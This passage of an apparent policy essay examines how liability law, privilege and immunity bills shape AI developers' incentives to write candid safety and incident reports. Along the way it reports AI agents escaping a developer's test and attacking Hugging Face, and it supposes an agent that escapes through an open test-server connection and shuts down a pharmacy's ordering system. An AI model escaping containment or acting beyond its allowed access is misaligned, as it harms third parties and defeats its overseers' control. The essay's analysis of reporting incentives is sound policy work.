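An outside reader with access to the full text can reduce this problem. In October 2025 Anthropic published a redacted report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and let METR read the complete version. In 2026 METR also gained the right to publish its findings about Anthropic without a company veto. OpenAI, by contrast, limited what METR could assess when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

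Giving up the veto is a real concession, because the company's lawyers can no longer tone down the wording. The legal risk may be smaller than it seems, because METR's findings aren't admissions by Anthropic unless the company adopts them, though they can still prove that it had notice. A developer can also still control what the evaluator sees, so the terms of access may matter more than the right to publish.

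### What lawyers remove before anyone publishes

All this evidence concerns published documents. Lawyers may change what a company's staff write to one another, which would be more serious, and the best evidence of that comes from outside AI.

The facts of the *Capital One* ruling help explain why the lawyers interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues became so wary of written reports on data breaches. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million people, the bank hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and would have needed such a report even if no one had sued. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. Lawyers could easily conclude that to keep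 a report confidential, a company had to withhold it from the people who could use it.

An AI developer that investigates an escaped agent must also choose whether to put its findings in a written report. Its engineers need to know exactly how the agent got out, but each copy they receive makes the report harder to protect from disclosure in a lawsuit. Insurers could push developers to write one anyway, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim over AI. This would be a considerable change, because cyber insurers have often sent clients straight to lawyers who discourage such reports.

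Meta's case is closer to AI safety testing, because the company was studying how its own products affect vulnerable users. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on Instagram. According to the most quoted slide, the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied, correctly, that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. Its researchers had written the slide for colleagues who knew that.

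In an email that September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wondered whether the company should change its approach to research on social issues. He observed that Apple didn't seem to study such things and attracted less criticism. The email, which came out in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, is direct evidence of the chilling effect, because Zuckerberg had the authority to order such a change.

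In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes block research on children in virtual reality. They said the lawyers told researchers they could handle a sensitive subject either by involving a lawyer from the start, so that the work might count as confidential legal advice, or by writing more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal". A month later, Judge Yvonne Williams in Washington, D.C., found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability. She ruled that Meta couldn't keep that advice confidential.

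Meta denies that it suppressed research and says its virtual-reality division has approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, since 2022. If so, it continued to research these issues. Meta also has an innocent explanation for one of the worst allegations, that a manager ordered staff to delete a recording in which a teenager described adults propositioning his younger brother. Privacy laws require companies to delete information about children under 13 that they collected without a parent's consent, so a legally required deletion can look like a cover-up.

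A company can lose interest in research that makes its product look harmful even without a leak or a lawsuit. In 2020, a year before Haugen's leak, Meta and the survey company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. According to court filings, those who did reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing the result. The company says the method was flawed because people who expected to feel better without Facebook would say that they did.

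No comparable record exists for the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The first may come from OpenAI's internal test results from 2024, which the Raine family's lawyers would need to prove what the company knew. If drafts of a system card survive among them, they would show which findings OpenAI's staff wrote down but the public never saw.

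## Laws that limit how safety reports can be used

Zuckerberg's worry that a company suffers for studying its own faults is old, and lawmakers have addressed it in other industries. Hospitals, airlines and road departments all keep records that would help an injured person's lawyer. American law protects some of these records so that people will keep writing them. The protections differ mainly in what they deny the injured person. Confidential filing prevents her from getting the government's copy of a report. A use restriction lets her read the report but not show it to a jury. A privilege keeps the document from her lawyers too, and an immunity bars her claim.

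### Reports that only an agency sees

Since 1976, American pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's licence, so it has NASA collect the reports and remove the names. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out about the mistake some other way. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

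An injured passenger loses little under this system. Her lawyers can still get the radar data, the maintenance records and the pilot's testimony, and without the promise the pilot might never have written the report.

State AI laws offer only part of this protection, because a plaintiff can still ask the developer for its own copy of an incident report. Congress prevented this for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Plaintiffs can't obtain a report that a company files under that law, or a draft it wrote only for that purpose, and they can't use either as evidence. They can still get server logs and ordinary emails about the attack. An AI law with the same clause would protect a developer's written account of an escaped agent, but not the agent's activity logs.

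A developer will also care who receives its report. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers therefore send their accounts to the official most likely to sue them. The FAA avoided this problem by having NASA collect its safety reports.

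### Reports that anyone can read but no jury sees

When a plane crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes a report on the probable cause. Federal law bars anyone from using any part of that report in a lawsuit for damages over the crash, so plaintiffs have to prove the cause with their own experts. The Board applies the bar to its conclusions but not to its investigators' factual reports, which lawyers may use. Lawyers may also question the investigators about what they saw, but not about who was at fault.

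Airlines and manufacturers can send engineers, but not lawyers, to help with the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations. The bar on using the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits probably helps the engineers speak freely, though it also stops the Board's opinion from deciding the case for the jury. If the same rule covered METR's report on OpenAI's escaped agents, Hugging Face could read the report but would have to prove any claim with its own records, of which it has plenty. A victim that noticed nothing, like the first two organisations Anthropic contacted, would lose more than Hugging Face under this rule.

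Use restrictions can be narrow. One federal law, for example, protects only the data that governments collect to apply for certain road safety grants. Plaintiffs can't demand that data in discovery or use it as evidence. In July 1996, Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a crash at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington. The county had already applied for a federal grant to make the intersection safer, and it received the money three weeks after her death. When her husband, Ignacio Guillen, asked for records of earlier crashes there, the county cited this law and refused.

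In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law but read it narrowly. The public works department could withhold crash reports it had gathered for the grant application, but the sheriff could not withhold the same reports if his office had written them for police work. The Court reasoned that Congress didn't mean to leave plaintiffs worse off than if the grants had never existed.

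A good principle for AI would be to protect tests from use as evidence if the developer ran them only because the law required them. Chat logs and ordinary engineering records would not be protected. But developers often use the same test record for both legal compliance and their own engineering, so a court would have to decide which purpose came first.

The closest precedent for protecting system cards is the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998. Many companies were afraid to say whether their software would fail on 1 January 2000, in case customers used the statement against them. The Act generally stopped opponents in a lawsuit from using a company's published statement to prove that it was true. But a plaintiff who quotes a system card to show what a developer knew isn't strictly using it to prove that the card was true, so a copy of the 1998 clause might still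 allow the use that AI developers fear most. The Act also dealt with a single bug that had a known date, and it protected only statements made before mid-2001, whereas AI developers would presumably want permanent protection.

### Reviews that lawyers can't demand

Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to send their analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations, which compare errors across many hospitals. Federal law classifies these analyses as "patient safety work product", which a patient's lawyers generally can't obtain or use in court. The patient still has a right to her medical record, and the law doesn't protect information that a hospital collects separately for other reasons.

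Hospitals and patients have disputed in court which records count as separate from the protected system. The supreme courts of Kentucky, in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), and Florida, in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), refused to let hospitals withhold incident reports required by state law just because the hospitals had put them in that system. An AI developer would face the same dispute if it put a report required by SB 53 into a privileged file.

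In a 2019 survey by the federal health department's inspector general, 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those said it was valuable. The survey doesn't show whether fewer patients got hurt.

A company not covered by such a statute can ask a judge to recognise a privilege for "self-critical analysis". In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., refused to give a dead patient's estate the minutes of hospital staff meetings, reasoning that doctors would stop speaking frankly if lawyers could read them. Many later judges have been less willing to recognise the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ruled that it did not protect the minutes of a ship's safety committee from an injured seaman who wanted them. The court thought companies would hold routine safety reviews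 anyway, partly to avoid lawsuits.

California's state courts are even stricter. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), an appeal court held that only the legislature can create a privilege, so OpenAI could hardly rely on the self-critical analysis privilege in the Raine case. Even in a court that recognises the privilege, tests before a model's release look more like the ship's routine meetings than an inquiry into a death.

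### Immunity in return for publication

Some states reward companies that report their own environmental violations. Under a 1995 Texas law, a company that audits itself, reports a violation and promptly fixes it can avoid state penalties. The immunity doesn't apply if the violation injured someone. Two AI bills would go much further by protecting developers from claims by people their models harm.

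In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for a model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. If a chatbot missed a dangerous combination of drugs and a doctor relied on it, the patient could still sue the doctor but not the developer. Adam Raine used ChatGPT himself, so the bill would not have affected his family's claims.

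In return, the developer would have to publish three things before release:

- a model card at least as rigorous as those of its competitors
- a model specification, including hidden instructions to the model and guidance for the people who rate its answers during training
- clear documentation for professionals of the model's known limits and failures

The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The bill would probably require developers to disclose more than any large developer publishes now. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, quotes her as saying that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", and its immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

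The bill's best provision would give a developer 30 days to update its documents after discovering a serious new kind of failure. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity for any later harm that the missing update caused. But the deadline starts only at discovery, so a developer could keep its immunity by not looking for failures. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, listed no cosponsors and no action after its introduction as of April 2026.

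The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) offered immunity for much larger disasters. It covered those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model acting alone in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would not be liable if it hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report with the model.

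The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol only had to give a "high-level summary" of subjects such as tests and safeguards, and nobody had to approve it. The developer could redact "proprietary information", a term that could cover almost anything. It could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference in ability or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

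OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill to shield AI firms from mass casualty liability, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the committee never voted on the bill and that the senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. The Illinois law that passed, SB 315, gives individuals no right to sue over a violation, but that is different from taking away a negligence claim they already had.

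### Confidential reports in the Frontier Act

The main federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give developers much less protection. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new Commerce Department official, who would limit access to staff who needed to know.

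Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the escape from OpenAI's test "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But under the bill, starting in 2028, the public would get only an annual summary of incidents with names omitted, unless the developer or someone else disclosed more.

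State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports. The bill wouldn't stop them from using a report in a consumer-protection case, or stop an injured person from demanding the developer's copy. It would override state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but not generally applicable laws, which should include negligence law.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. That organisation would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury, but injured people would keep their claim against the developer. The assessments would be exempt from FOIA, although the developer would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days.

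After each assessment, the developer would have 14 days to write a plan for fixing the faults. If it promised a repair and didn't make it, the plan could be a plaintiff's best evidence, because the bill doesn't restrict how the plan can be used. The developer would have a strong reason either to make the repair or to promise very little.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) had reported in August that one of the bill's supporters wanted the committee to take it up that month. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, as of 17 September, none of the AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Both federal bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends on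 3 January 2027.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying. Cimino wrote that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability", meaning judge-made rules such as negligence. If so, Anthropic didn't ask Congress for immunity from lawsuits by injured people, even though it had reason to fear that they would quote its documents. Mowshowitz objected mainly to other parts of the draft, such as how far it overrode state safety laws and how difficult it made it for the government to block a dangerous model.

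### Proposals for candid early reports

Researchers have suggested incentives for reporting that could limit injured people's legal rights much less than SB 3444 would. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage developers to report incidents early and candidly. It also recommends compulsory reports of near misses, independent investigations of serious incidents, and rules on which data developers must preserve. The preservation rules would help plaintiffs because developers' logs would still exist even if the law protected the report.

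Injured people could lose a lot if such a safe harbour blocked lawsuits, but they would lose nothing if regulators only waived their own fines, as the FAA does for pilots. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which could mean either liability for making a report or liability for the harm that the report describes. It also suggests a kind of bond, which would reward candour without stopping anyone from using the reports as evidence. Developers would pay money in advance and get it back gradually as long as they reported in good faith.

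Developers and outside evaluators can also settle part of the problem by contract. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They list four options for disclosing the results: say nothing, announce only that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could redact sensitive information but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

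Charnock and colleagues recognise that developers may worry about the legal risk and recommend agreeing in advance on legal protections and on what to do if a court demands documents. But a contract can't bind a court, so without a new law, a plaintiff could use a detailed quarterly report much as the Raine family's lawyers used the GPT-5 system card.

### One incident under four rules

Suppose an AI agent gets out of a developer's test in May, enters a pharmacy's computers and shuts down its ordering system for two days. A customer can't get her insulin and spends a week in hospital. The developer's incident report contains three facts: the agent escaped through an open connection on a test server, two other agents had used the same route in March, and the company has now closed it. The fact about March matters most to the customer because it proves that the developer knew about the route.

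This is roughly what each rule would allow, assuming that the immunity excludes recklessness:

| Reader | Confidential filing | Use restriction | Privilege | Immunity for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, before suing | Can't read the report | Can read it | Can't read it | Can read it |
| Customer, in court | Can demand the developer's copy | Must prove the facts from other records | Must prove the facts from other records | Loses unless she proves recklessness |
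| State attorney general | Can read it if the law sends it to that office | Can read it, and perhaps use it to seek a penalty | Probably can't read it | Can read it and use it |
| Rival developers | See a summary without names at most | Can look for the same fault | Learn of the fault only if a shared safety body tells them | Can look for the same fault |

Of the two rules under which the report is published, the use restriction is far better for the customer. She learns from the report who developed the agent and that something happened in March. Her lawyers can then demand the March logs and question the engineers. She can't use the report's own words as evidence, but she can still try to prove the same facts from other sources. Under a privilege or a confidential filing, she might never learn that an AI agent had caused the shutdown, and a right to demand documents would then be useless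 to her.

To get around the immunity, the customer must prove recklessness, and her best evidence is the sentence in the developer's report showing that the company knew about the escapes in March and left the connection open. The immunity would therefore give the developer's lawyer more reason to delete that sentence, even though the law was supposed to encourage candour. A legislature could avoid this by combining the immunity with a use restriction, but recklessness would then be very hard to prove.

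Neither AI bill would stop this customer from suing. The RISE Act would not apply because no licensed professional was using the agent to serve her, and SB 3444 covered only much larger disasters.

### What happened when hospitals admitted their mistakes

The best-known evidence that candour can reduce claims comes from the University of Michigan's health system. Between 2001 and 2003, it began to investigate injuries promptly, tell patients what had gone wrong, and apologise and offer compensation when it was at fault, but it continued to defend care it considered reasonable. In a 2010 study, Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the system's records from before and after the change, covering 1995 to 2007.

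| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim, in years | 1.36 | 0.95 |

The monthly cost of claims also fell by about 59 percent. But malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, and the researchers had no comparison hospital, so they couldn't say how much of the drop the programme had caused. The university also employed its doctors and insured itself, which made it easier to take responsibility and pay quickly.

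In 2018 Kachalia and another team compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with hospitals that hadn't. Trends in new claims and legal costs were better at some of the four, and liability didn't get worse at any of them. This result is weaker than the Michigan one but more reliable because the study had a comparison group. It suggests that hospitals can admit mistakes without paying more overall.

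These hospitals notified injured patients directly and paid them if the hospital was at fault. In a system card, a developer tells the public that a model sometimes fails, but does not tell individual users that it failed them or offer them money. A developer that copied Michigan would search its logs after finding a dangerous fault, contact the people the fault had harmed, and offer to compensate them. None of the AI bills would require this.

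Protection alone seems to do much less. Most states have "apology laws", which are meant to reduce lawsuits by stopping patients from using some or all of a doctor's apology as evidence. In 2019, Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied claims from a national malpractice insurer and found that these laws made little difference for surgeons. Doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery became more likely to be sued, and the average payment rose. An apology may alert a patient to a mistake they would otherwise never have known about, and the patient can then prove it with other evidence.

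### The case against protection

A confidential reporting system can hide a danger from the people who most need to know about it. For years the US Food and Drug Administration let makers of some medical devices file summaries of malfunctions outside its public database. In 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions from surgical staplers for 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The regulator had these reports, but a surgeon who checked the public database would have badly underestimated the risk. The agency then ended the programme and released the data.

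Legal protection can also reward companies for paperwork that reveals little. In 2004, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico studied a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that report their own environmental violations. They found that the violations companies reported were typically minor compared with those the government found itself, and often concerned missing records. SB 3444 would have been especially easy to exploit, because a developer could have earned immunity with a vague protocol. The RISE Act's standard for a model card depends on what other developers' cards contain, so a card with little detail would qualify if the others were no more detailed.

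The most serious objection to these laws is that they may remove the pressure that produces candid reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for a developer's other duties. A 2008 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel partly supports this view. It found that facilities were more likely to report their own environmental violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. But facilities were also more likely to report if they got immunity from prosecution. Pressure and protection can therefore both encourage reporting, at least when the immunity covers penalties and doesn't block other people's claims.

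The escaped agents show why a developer might still want legal protection for its safety reports. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent incidents on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress could require incident reports. If he is right, a frank report could help other developers fix the same faults cheaply. But it would also be strong evidence of negligence, because it would show that the developer had neglected a well-known precaution.

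Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that careful developers lower their liability by being transparent. They point out that American courts judge a company by what is reasonable, even if its whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most tugs didn't have them. A developer that documents its precautions can show that it did what was reasonable, as OpenAI did in *Walters*.

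Their evidence comes mainly from the nuclear industry, where researchers consulted judges, lawyers and insurers. These experts agreed that good records of how a company manages risk could significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than a comparison of actual claims. The records were also meant to satisfy outsiders while protecting sensitive information, so they differed from public lists of failures.

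The argument is convincing when a developer fixes a fault before release, but many system cards also describe faults that remain. A careful developer may have good reason to release an imperfect model, such as that it is safer than the one it replaces, but the card will still be proof that the developer knew about the faults.

Besides transparency, Kierans and colleagues suggest that a limit on liability, like the one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, could encourage developers to adopt strict safety standards. The Act caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident, but it also requires reactor operators to maintain insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion for victims. SB 3444 would have given developers complete immunity from negligence claims without setting aside any money for the people they harmed.
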